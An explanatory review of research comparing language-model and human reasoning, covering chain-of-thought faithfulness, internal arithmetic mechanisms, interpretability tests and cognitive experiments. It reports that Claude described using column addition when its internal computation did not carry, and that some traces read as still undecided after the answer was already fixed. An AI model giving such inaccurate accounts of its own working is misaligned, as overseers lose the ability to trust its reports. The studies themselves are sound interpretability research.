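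Some changes of answer were visible in both the text and the activations. On a question about Python, the probe's top prediction was option B until the trace reached the differences between versions 2 and 3, and then it changed to C. According to the paper's abstract, backtracking and "aha" moments occur almost exclusively in responses with large internal shifts. But in R1's recall traces, they occurred in 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% when it was not, and they didn't reliably coincide with a shift.

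Goodfire calls a trace performative when it still reads as undecided after the answer is available inside the network. The later steps could be a check rather than a pretence, as when a pupil guesses 24 for 62 − 38 and then works through the columns. On the recall questions, though, these steps rarely changed much. Stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence cut tokens by 68% and kept 97% of its accuracy.

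A probe may detect the word a model is about to write rather than a decision, because the model's activations have to favour a word just before it is written. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles with several candidate answers. They probed the activations just before a trace first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to predict the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. With a different model and MMLU questions, the final answer was easier to read from the activations than the next candidate. Goodfire's recall results are fairly safe from this objection, because forced answers agreed with the probes.

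The pattern may differ again in arithmetic. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) trained separate probes for each intermediate value at each position and concluded that models work out the answers to multi-step problems while writing the steps.

### Whether to read traces as thoughts

Subbarao Kambhampati's group has striking evidence against reading traces as thoughts. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on the maze problems from Palod and colleagues' study of trace length. Some models learnt from mazes with correct routes and the correct record of an A* search. Others learnt from the same mazes and routes, but each search record came from a different maze. A program then checked every line of the traces the trained models wrote.

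| Training | Correct routes | Correct routes after reinforcement learning | Valid traces among correct routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traces | 10.0% | not tested | none written |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | about 98% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% |

The mismatched traces, which described searches of other mazes, helped as much as the correct ones. With a second type of maze, the model trained on correct traces went from 56% to 89% accuracy after reinforcement learning that rewarded the answer. The training also lowered the share of its correct routes that came with a valid trace, from 81% to 43%.

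Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude that researchers should stop calling these traces reasoning or thinking. In their view, a trace is an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, and it may make sense to readers but need not. It reads like human working because the model learnt from human working, though they say that human-likeness isn't their main concern. They also report an experiment in which showing people traces, or summaries of them, made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

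The maze results refute the general claim that steps must make sense to help. They are weaker evidence about R1 or GPT-OSS, because the maze models never saw ordinary language and half of them were trained from the start on traces unrelated to the maze. Large models have learnt from text in which the working is usually relevant to the answer. When Ballon and colleagues gave such models a trace from another question, accuracy stayed about the same or fell.

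The case for taking traces seriously starts from problems that models can't solve without them. If a model gets a question right only after writing its own steps, and random or mismatched text doesn't help, then the steps must carry information about that question. Kambhampati and colleagues could reply that the information might be in a private code, like the numbers that are ten too high, but models would have to share that code, because one model can continue another's trace even when a different company trained it. When Cox and colleagues rewrote traces so that a reader would draw the opposite conclusion, the models often reached that conclusion too.

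The simplest explanation is that large models mostly use the words in their written steps with something like the ordinary meaning. A model can do this and still leave out a hint from its steps, or write "I need to recall the term" when the answer is already available. The set of problems that require steps also changes over time, because recent models can solve more problems without writing any.

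### Necessary steps and human steps

Even when a model depends on its steps, a person may not take the same ones. The program that subtracts by counting up from the smaller number would give wrong answers if someone altered its running count, whether or not any pupil subtracts that way. Similarly, a maze model might depend on every line of its search record, but nobody thinks that people solve mazes by listing squares with two numbers for each.

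Pupils remember their work from one word to the next and use paper to supplement that memory, while a model has only the text to carry its work forward. Removing a model's written steps could therefore lower its accuracy as much as taking away a pupil's paper, but for a different reason.

Suppose an experimenter changes "5 + 3" to "5 − 3" in a model's trace for the problem about Bob's apples, and the answer changes from 8 to 2. She has shown that the written plus sign led to the mistake. She still doesn't know why the network produced a plus sign, or how it got from "5 + 3" to 8, and she would need to know both to compare the model with the child.

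## How models do arithmetic internally

Researchers have to look inside a network to learn how it gets from "5 + 3" to 8. Longer sums are easier to study because the school method for them has several known steps, and researchers can check for each one.

### Column addition as the standard

To add 36 and 59 in columns, a pupil starts on the right. 6 + 9 is 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9, and the answer is 95. If a and b are the two digits in a column and c is the carry coming into it, the rule for every column is

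digit to write = (a + b + c) mod 10

carry to the next column = 1 if a + b + c ≥ 10, otherwise 0

where "mod 10" means the remainder after dividing by 10. The only thing that passes from one column to the next is the carry. A network that adds this way should therefore have some internal state that differs between 36 + 59, which has a carry, and 36 + 52, which doesn't, and that state should raise the tens digit by one.

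### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, when it added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. The researchers looked for features, patterns of internal activity that a person can interpret, and traced how some features activate others. They found two parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

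Neither path in Claude carries a digit. In the school method, the tens digits add up to 8 and the carry raises this to 9. Claude instead uses the rough estimate to choose 95 over 85, which works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

The last-digit path partly resembles how people add, since they also memorise that 6 and 9 make 15. The researchers tested this path by replacing the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9" while the model was completing an academic citation whose year depended on a similar addition. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

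When asked how it had got 95, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learnt to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance. A psychologist who took Claude's reply at face value would have wrongly concluded that it used column addition. But Claude gave this explanation after the answer, so the example doesn't show that working written before an answer would be equally misleading.

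Anthropic says that its tools may produce some of what researchers see, and that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The model could therefore be carrying digits in computation that the method missed.

### Numbers on dials

A different line of research asks how a network represents a number in the first place. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a model's internal state for a number a is largely a mixture of nine quantities:

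a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair of cosine and sine gives a position on a circle, so the four pairs work like four dials. On the dial with T = 10, the pointer goes all the way round every ten numbers, so for 36 it is at 6. On the dial with T = 100, it is at 36. The quantity a itself increases steadily, and combining that increase with a circle makes a helix.

Numbers on dials can be added by turning the pointers. For 36 + 59, the pointer on the ten-dial moves 6 tenths of a turn and then another 9 tenths, which is one and a half turns, and stops at 5. The pointer on the hundred-dial stops at 95. The mathematics is the usual rule for adding angles:

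cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. To test whether GPT-J uses the dials, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, replaced its internal state for that number with the state for the right one, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. At the most effective layer, the score rose by 8.34 with the real state, by 7.21 with the nine-quantity helix in its place, and by only 3.09 with a polynomial of as many terms. Removing the helix from the state did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

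They also worked out roughly where each stage happens in GPT-J. In the middle layers, a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, copy both helices to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. However, they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, so the rule for adding angles is still a hypothesis. They also think the Clock may be only one of several methods the models combine, since the helix for the sum explained less in Llama than in the other two models.

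The dials would be enough for a network to use Claude's two paths. The ten-dial gives the last digit, and a rough reading of the hundred-dial or of the steady increase gives the size. A full turn of the ten-dial corresponds to a carry. The dial's position doesn't show that the turn happened, but this doesn't matter if the network can get the size of the answer elsewhere. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the helix to decimal digits, which also repeat every ten numbers. The representations are similar, but the similarity doesn't extend to the procedure.

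### A collection of small rules

An earlier paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), examined individual neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and found no single algorithm. In one example, 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron activates because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls in a certain range. No single neuron identifies 158, but their small effects add up to give it the highest score.

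Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3 8B, they could assign 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems that rule covered, and by less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further, partly because several other rules also support each answer.

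The researchers also examined Pythia-6.9B at earlier stages of its training to see whether it had first used a tidier method and added the rules later. The rules appeared gradually, and at every stage tested, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers therefore found no sign of an earlier method that the rules had replaced.

These results are more compatible with the dials than the names suggest. One account treats a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 as a small rule, while the other treats it as reading the ten-dial. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons with values calculated from the dials, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. The two papers may largely describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail, though they disagree about whether to call it an algorithm.

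Neither paper found column addition, but the models studied had little chance to use it. Llama 3 reads every number up to 999 as a single token, so it receives 36 as one symbol rather than a 3 and a 6. A pupil who learnt a separate symbol for each number wouldn't add in columns either. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

### Which digits networks learn first

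Two studies from 2026 trained small networks that read one digit at a time, and reached nearly opposite conclusions about how closely the networks' learning resembles human learning.

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add four numbers of up to three digits, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. They reported that the networks learnt the digits of the answer from left to right, becoming accurate on the thousands first and the units last. In the school method, the thousands digit comes last because it depends on the carries from all the other columns. Training the networks to write the answer backwards, with the units first, did not change the order in which they learnt the digits.

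In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (July 2026), Qiu, Li and colleagues trained a network to add two five-digit numbers and found that it learnt the units digit much faster than the other digits. They conclude that such networks may share cognitive processes with human learners.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Four numbers, up to three digits each | Two numbers, five digits each |
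| Network | Six layers | One layer |
| Measure of learning | Error rate for each digit | Training loss for each digit |
| Learnt first | Thousands digit | Units digit |
| Evidence from inside the network | None | Maps of where attention heads look |

Zhao and colleagues explain their result by what a network can learn from one digit at a time. If one of the four numbers begins with 9, the total is probably large, so that digit alone says something about the thousands digit of the answer. If one of the numbers ends in 6, the answer is still equally likely to end in any digit. This changes once the carry is known. If the units column produces no carry, its four digits add up to less than 10, and a 6 among them means that the answer must end in 6, 7, 8 or 9. In the notation of information theory, where I(x, y) measures how much x reveals about y,

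I(units digit of one number, units digit of the answer) = 0

I(units digit of one number, units digit of the answer | carry) > 0

One proposal is that a network first learns the top digit from the obvious clues, which gives it some information about carries, and that this information makes the next digit learnable. In an experiment that supports this, a network trained on answers whose thousands digit had been replaced with a random one never did better than chance on the lower digits.

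This explanation can't be complete, because the same equations hold for two numbers, yet Qiu and colleagues' network learnt the units first. The number of digits probably matters as well. With two numbers, the units digit of the answer depends on two digits, which have only 100 combinations, while with four numbers it depends on four digits, which have 10,000. Both papers also studied multiplication by a single digit, where the units digit again depends on only two digits. Their results for this task broadly agree, since both found that networks learn the two ends of the answer sooner than the middle.

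The results are compatible, but each is a reason not to generalise from the other. Networks don't always learn addition from the leading digit down, and learning the units first is weak evidence of a human-like process, because almost any learner will master the easiest part first. The order in which a network learns the digits also need not match the order in which it calculates them. A network that learnt the thousands digit first could be using carries to calculate it by the end of training.

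### Separate heads for adding and carrying

Qiu and colleagues also found that one attention head in their trained network attends to the two digits in the current column, and another attends to the column to the right, where a carry would come from. This is closer to the school method than anything in the larger models.

A map of what a head attends to doesn't establish what it computes, though. For addition, the paper reports only such maps, and the researchers chose the number of heads that gave the clearest division of labour. They tested the heads' roles by disabling them, but only for multiplication. Disabling one head raised the average loss on basic digit products to 5.55, compared with 0.32 and 0.63 when they disabled each of the other two. Different heads mattered most for problems that involved carrying. These results are decent evidence that the multiplication network has specialised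 parts.

The addition network also differs from a pupil in that it writes the answer from left to right, so it has to work out the carries before it has written the digits they come from. In 77778 + 22222, the units make 10 and every other column makes 9 until the carry reaches it, so the carry passes through all the columns and produces 100000. A pupil working from the right just carries 1 each time. The network has to write the first digit first, and that digit depends on the units, but Qiu and colleagues found that each head covers only three neighbouring digits. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports that an earlier one-layer network with three heads failed on this kind of sum.

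Ordinary accuracy scores barely reflect such failures. With random digits, the units column produces a carry 45% of the time, and each of the other four columns has a 10% chance of adding up to 9. A carry therefore runs through all four in about 1 in 22,000 sums (0.45 × 0.1⁴). Qiu and colleagues tested their networks on 10,000 random sums, which would contain fewer than one such case on average. Their three-head network's 99.9% accuracy on addition is therefore compatible with a method that fails whenever a carry must pass through many columns.

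### Testing for a carry inside a network

A more direct way to find out whether a network uses a carry is to change the part of the network that seems to represent it and observe the effect on the answer. In the framework of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if changing a part of the network has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

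The usual test is an interchange intervention, which uses two problems. The *base* is the problem the network has to answer, and the *source* supplies the new value. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11.

1. In the base, the units make 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91.
2. In the source, the units make 9, so the carry is 0.
3. If the carry from the source replaced the one in the base, the units digit would still be 1, but the tens would be 2 + 6 + 0 = 8. The algorithm therefore predicts 81.
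4. The researcher runs the network on the source and saves the part of its internal state that she thinks holds the carry.
5. She then runs the network on the base, overwrites the same part with the saved state, and lets the network finish.

If the network answers 81, the result supports her hypothesis. If it still answers 91, that part doesn't control the carry, or doesn't do so alone. If it answers 29, she has probably copied the whole problem.

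She repeats this with many pairs and calculates the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (number of pairs where the network gives the algorithm's predicted answer) ÷ (number of pairs tested)

Only pairs in which one sum has a carry and the other doesn't are informative. If the source also has a carry, as 35 + 48 does, the algorithm predicts that the answer will stay at 91, so a part of the network that does nothing passes the test. About half of random pairs match on whether the units carry (0.45² + 0.55² ≈ 0.51), so an irrelevant part would score about 50% on them.

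Networks rarely keep a variable in one neuron, so researchers usually search for it with an alignment map. The map φ translates the network's state into new coordinates, one of which is supposed to be the carry. The researcher swaps that coordinate and translates back:

new state = φ⁻¹(φ(base state), with the carry coordinate taken from φ(source state))

In the standard method, φ is a rotation, and a computer adjusts it until the intervention accuracy is as high as possible.

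### When the test is too easy to pass

A flexible enough map can do the computation that the test is meant to find in the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers allow any reversible map, they can match practically any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer's state still identifies the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some state that produces it. Under these conditions, a map could compute whether 18 + 11 has a carry and then produce whatever state makes the network answer 81. The network would pass the test even if it never computed a carry.

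They showed that this can happen in practice with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a sufficiently complex map, the intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained language models with random parameters, which couldn't do the task.

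One reply is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps, the match was close to perfect only after the model was fully trained, and it improved roughly in step with the model's performance. Restricting the maps this way assumes that networks store information in a linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that critics have questioned this assumption, but that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable in any other form.

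Another reply is to test the map on new material. The proof guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a map learnt from some examples will work on others. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared during fitting. For addition, a researcher could fit the map on some numbers and test it on others. Requiring each variable in the algorithm to have its own part of the network also helps, because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a variable is.

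Even simple maps can give misleading results, and the clearest example is the carry. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. They could not find one using rotations. A slightly more flexible linear map made the answers change as column addition predicts, which meets the usual standard for showing that a network uses a carry.

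They then examined the two directions that the map had picked out. Along the first, the network's states separated sums with a carry from sums without one. Moving the state along the second, which was at right angles to the first, raised or lowered the answer by 10. The map had connected the two, so swapping the carry information pushed the state in the second direction. In a genuine case, where the model matched a verb to a singular or plural subject, the two directions lined up.

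Two further results suggest that the network doesn't make this connection itself. Removing both dimensions lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, though this isn't conclusive because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers could also use the same carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, whereas a real carry from the units column is always worth 10.

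Llama's state therefore contains information about whether a sum has a carry, but nobody has shown that the model uses it the way a pupil does. The failure of rotations fits the evidence that such models combine a rough size for the answer with its last digit, but it doesn't rule out a carry, because the search covered only one position in the text and one kind of map.

### What people do when they add

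Column addition is a convenient standard because teachers can write it down completely, but people also add in other ways. Someone adding 36 and 59 in her head might add 60 to 36 and take away 1, or add 30 and 50 first and then add 15, the sum of 6 and 9. The same person may use different methods for different sums.

Claude answered without writing out any steps, so a fairer comparison would be with people doing mental arithmetic, who might also notice that the answer is a bit over 90 and must end in 5. Claude doesn't carry, so it doesn't use the school method, but it may still resemble people who don't use that method either. To test this, researchers would need a description of human mental addition as precise as the rule for adding in columns, and the human mechanisms are only partly known. Qiu and colleagues cite research on human learners to support their comparison, but they tested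 only networks.

The comparison changes again when a model writes out its working. If it writes "6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1" and then uses that 1 in the tens column, the text holds the carry and the network only has to add single digits. The model would then be following the same column-by-column procedure as a pupil, even if the network uses dials or small rules to get each column's sum.

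## Experiments that can tell shared mechanisms from shared behaviour

A pupil may write "carry 1" because she would otherwise forget the 1, while a model may write it because textbooks do. Both get the sum right, and watching them solve more sums of the same kind won't show which explanation fits which solver. A researcher has to change something for which the two explanations predict different results, such as the model's training text or how much it has to keep track of, and see whether the human-like pattern changes too.

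### Controlling what the model has read

Outsiders rarely know what data a commercial model was trained on, so they can hardly ever rule out that it copied a human pattern. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, avoided this problem by training their own model, Arithmetic-GPT, which has about 10 million parameters. They trained it on a million lines such as "0.5*100=+50" and no ordinary text.

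The human behaviour they wanted to explain was how people choose between gambles. Suppose gamble A gives a 10% chance of winning $10 and a 90% chance of losing $12, while gamble B gives a 60% chance of winning $22 and a 40% chance of losing $13. The expected value of a gamble is each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

EV = Σ pᵢ × xᵢ

This comes to −$9.80 for A and $8.00 for B. People don't always choose the option with the higher expected value, and they deviate in regular ways, for example by giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The researchers also looked at choices between a small payment soon and a larger one later.

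A model trained only on sums should help to predict human choices if models resemble people here because they learn to calculate expected values, but not if the resemblance comes only from having read what people write. Zhu and colleagues gave such a model each option as a sum, then fitted a regression from its internal activity to the share of people who chose the option. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each predictor explained on problems left out of the fitting.

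| Predictor | Gambles | Delayed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, numbers as common as in real life | 57.7% | 83.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, all numbers equally common | 56.4% | 81.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, real-life numbers but spoiled answers | 38.5% | 68.3% |
| The same network without any training | 33.1% | 50.4% |
| A network trained directly on people's choices | 62.3% | 84.9% |

The researchers corrupted the answers by randomising their plus and minus signs. Performance on gambles fell by 19 points, so the network has to learn something about correct calculation, not just see plausible numbers. Matching how often the numbers occur in real life improved performance by only one or two points.

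The network's internal scale for probabilities was also distorted much as psychologists find in people. Its scale for money was a weaker match, weighting a loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, compared with about 2.25 times in the classic human estimate. The researchers' description of a quantitative match therefore seems generous.

The choices come from a regression, not from Arithmetic-GPT itself. The regression uses 960 numbers from inside the network, weighted to fit human choices. The experiment shows that a good fit doesn't require training on human text, but a large model trained on such text could still resemble people because of it. Zhu and colleagues think such models are better suited to studying what problem people are solving, and they don't present the network as a model of the process people use to solve it.

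### Making habit and procedure disagree

In base nine the digits run from 0 to 8, and a carry is worth nine instead of ten. To add 45 and 34, a solver finds that 5 and 4 make nine, writes 0 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, so the answer is 80. In base ten the same digits give 79 without any carry. Someone who understands carrying has to change one number in the procedure, while someone with a habit of base-ten answers will write 79, which isn't a valid base-nine number because it contains a 9.

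The test has to use sums whose answers differ between the two bases. If no column reaches nine, as in 41 + 34 = 75, the answer is the same in both. About 24% of random two-digit sums in base nine are like this, so a model that ignored the instruction and added in base ten would still get that share right.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave language models 11 tests that each altered a familiar task, including addition in base nine and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. According to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*, GPT-4 got over 95% of sums right in base ten and under 20% in base nine. To check that the models had understood the instruction, the researchers also asked which number follows a given one (in base nine, 40 follows 38).

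All four models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. Familiarity, rather than a general method of carrying, explains this order. Giving GPT-4 sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap between base ten and the other bases but didn't close it. Still, conditions that made the ordinary version of a task harder tended to do the same to the altered version, and Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

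Reasoning models have changed the evidence on arithmetic. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 was much less sensitive than earlier models to how common a task is, although some sensitivity reappeared on harder versions and in the number of tokens o1 used. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints traces in which models add 66 and 50 in base seven. They work out that 6 + 5 is 11, that 11 is one seven and 4 left over, and that the answer is 146. One then checks the answer in base ten, where 48 + 35 = 83. The written steps, at least, follow the school method for addition, with seven in place of ten.

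Models still have trouble with other altered tasks. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changed facts in databases to contradict what models had learnt. GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy did not fall when it only had to look up an entry, but it fell from 77% to 58% on questions that needed a long chain of steps. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning dropped from 74.8% to 41.2% when a premise contradicted what it remembered. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports losses of up to 60% for o1 and DeepSeek-R1 after a change to one phrase in a school-level problem. The rule change is explicit in a base-nine question, whereas one altered phrase is easy to miss, and many pupils would miss it too.

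Wu and colleagues also tested no people, which is the main weakness of their study as evidence about human-likeness. They suppose that people could adapt to the altered tasks given enough time, which is plausible, but most adults would be slow in base nine and would make mistakes. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish a model from a person. The wrong answers are more useful because different mistakes can produce different answers. In base nine, 45 + 34 is 80, but a solver that forgets the carry writes 70, and one that falls back on base ten writes 79.

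Repeating a question also helps. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models sums and products in bases seven and ten, with 32 attempts at each problem. Models with similar first-attempt accuracy could differ greatly in how many problems they solved at least once. A model that is right half the time might solve the same half of the problems on every attempt, which suggests a faulty procedure, or solve every problem on half its attempts, which looks more like slips.

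### Turning the written steps on and off

If written steps do for a model what verbal thinking does for a person, they should help on the same tasks and also do harm on the same tasks. The harmful cases are more interesting, because training that rewards correct answers gives a model no reason to acquire them. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they think in words, and gave them to models with and without written steps. These are GPT-4o's results:

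| Task | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string of letters fits a hidden grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Pick out a face seen earlier | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn labels that mostly follow a rule but have exceptions | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Spot that two statements contradict each other | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judge how far two cups can tilt before they spill | 38% | 40% |
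| Choose the best of four flats from many details | 57% | 56% |

Working step by step lowered most models' performance on the first three tasks, as it does for people. The most specific result came from the third task, in which each list had ten vehicles and one feature predicted the right label for eight of them. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so a solver could get all ten right by memorising which label went with which plate. People who explain their answers tend to look for a general rule and get the exceptions wrong. GPT-4o with written steps stayed at about eight out of ten, the score that following the rule would give.

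On the other three tasks the models mostly didn't share the human difficulty. Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for each. The people in the logic study had no training in logic, while models have read a great deal of it. Tilting cups draws on experience of movement, which models lack, so writing steps couldn't disrupt it. The details of the flats overload human memory, but a model can reread them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained at least 10 points from writing steps at each level of difficulty. These explanations are sensible, though the researchers admit that adapting the tasks might have removed the effect instead.

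The three matches suggest that people and models share a limit that comes with putting things into words, which is a fairly coarse similarity. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the two work in the same way. The manipulation also differs somewhat between them. A person who isn't asked to verbalise can still think silently for as long as she likes, while a model that must answer at once has nowhere to write out intermediate steps. The largest drop in the grammar task, from 94.0% to 57.7%, also comes from comparing two different models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, because the researchers couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning.

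Russin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks*, asked why reasoning in steps sometimes helps. One possibility is that each step is familiar even when the whole problem isn't. The researchers trained small networks on artificial analogies in which symbols from different groups almost never appeared together. The networks failed on analogies between groups when they answered directly but succeeded when they first wrote down the relation.

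The other possibility is that steps keep competing ideas separate. Russin and colleagues mixed two analogies in one puzzle: library is to book as stable is to horse, and story is to building as layer is to cake. The solver has to work out which words belong together, and "story" is misleading because it also fits with "book". People were slower and less accurate on these puzzles than on ones where the obvious pairing was right, and the better models were less accurate too.

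Encouraging people to take the two analogies one at a time slowed them down but didn't make them more accurate overall, though those who spent longer on the correct pairing did better. The models did worse when they had to write out both possible pairings first, and the researchers call their results with written steps inconclusive. People and models therefore both show the interference, but there is no good evidence yet that the same remedy helps both.

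The content of the steps evidently matters. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* found that models often work backwards from the answer options to justify one of them, and that making them reason before looking for a match reduced the problem. Experiments with multiple-choice questions may therefore be measuring this tendency.

Comparisons of models with reasoning on and off also go out of date. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), reasoning raised six models' accuracy at counting letters from 80.3% to 99.3%, but the two Claude models scored 100% with and without it, so the comparison cannot show what reasoning does for them.

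### Time pressure and memory load

Under time pressure, people might stop reasoning and guess, or they might go through the same steps more carelessly. Prystawski and Goodman (2025), in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, designed a task in which these two possibilities would produce different results. Participants learnt whether each pair of neighbouring lights in a row of five always matched or always differed. They then had to predict one light from another, sometimes several lights away. Half of them had five seconds for each prediction.

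If a person gets each link wrong with probability e, and two mistakes cancel out, the chance of a correct answer across n links is

P(correct) = ½ × [1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ]

With e at 5%, someone is right 95% of the time about a neighbouring light and 83% of the time about a light four links away. With e at 25%, the figures are 75% and 53%. If people were guessing instead, their accuracy would stay high for neighbouring lights, which they had practised, and fall to 50% for all others.

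Before they began, Prystawski and Goodman registered a prediction of something like the guessing pattern, which turned out to be wrong. The time limit hurt predictions about neighbouring lights at least as much as the others, which fits careless steps better. Prystawski and Goodman acknowledge that other accounts would also fit, such as careful reasoning that stops when time runs out.

Time pressure on a model could take several forms. A token limit reduces the number of steps it can take. The effort settings in the studies of trace length are a milder version, and they barely changed the length of arithmetic traces. Prystawski and Goodman instead reduced the work done within each step. They trained eight-layer networks on the lights and read the prediction for each link from an earlier layer. Predictions from layer 4 resembled those of people with the time limit, and predictions from layer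 6 resembled those of people without it.

This is a neat equivalent, but the researchers made the networks follow the links in the right order, so the fit can't show that a model would reason step by step without that constraint. It also isn't obvious why layer 6 of an eight-layer network should correspond to a person with unlimited time.

Memory load is harder to adapt for models. Psychologists can ask someone to hold a string of letters in mind while adding, but a model given the same instruction can look back at the letters whenever it needs them. Giving it two problems at once may be a better equivalent. If a model solves 90% of single problems, it should solve both problems in a pair about 81% of the time, and a lower figure means the problems interfere with each other. In Russin and colleagues' experiments, two of the three best models did worse on pairs of unrelated analogies than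 their accuracy on single ones implied.

### Errors that adults don't make

Opedal and colleagues proposed testing models for biases that children have and adults don't, because imitation of mostly adult text is a poor explanation for such biases. The obvious candidate is doing better on transfer problems than on comparison problems, as most of their models did.

No published study seems to have carried out the test in full, and its results would be open to other explanations. Adults not only describe children's mistakes but also write textbooks for children. If those books contain more problems about giving apples away than about comparing them, a model could learn the preference from frequency alone. Adults may also still have a bias that they don't show because they usually overcome it. If it came back when they had to answer quickly, their writing might contain traces of it.

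A researcher could address the first two difficulties by training small models on text that contains equal numbers of both types of problem and no commentary on pupils' errors. If the models still showed a preference, it would be hard to attribute it to the text. Large models would have to be tested on a bias in children that psychologists discovered after the model's training text was collected. There are probably few such biases, but testing even one would be more informative than another test of a bias that has been in textbooks for decades.

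### Fitting one model to people and machines

Two solvers can get the same score for different reasons, one because it forgets evidence and the other because it chooses carelessly. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* tries to separate such reasons by describing people and language models with the same few numbers. The task has four buttons. One lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, during which some buttons are occasionally unavailable, and then says which button is biased.

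If the first press of button A gives red, the probability that A is the biased button rises from 25% to 37.5%, and a second red takes it to 52%. The researchers' model of the player starts from these ideal probabilities and adds ways of falling short of them. One parameter, β, is for memory. When it is positive, a piece of evidence from k rounds ago counts for only

weight = exp(−β × k)

so with β = 0.5, what happened four rounds ago has 14% of its original weight. When β is 0 the player forgets nothing, and when it is negative the player clings to early evidence. Other parameters describe how consistently the player acts on the evidence, any fondness for particular buttons, and attention to which ones are available.

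Forty-six people completed 100 games each and found the biased button about 61% of the time, compared with 67.8% for perfect play. The best language models did about as well. Extended reasoning moved the models' parameters towards the human ones, and brought the models closer to people than training on human choices brought Centaur-style models.

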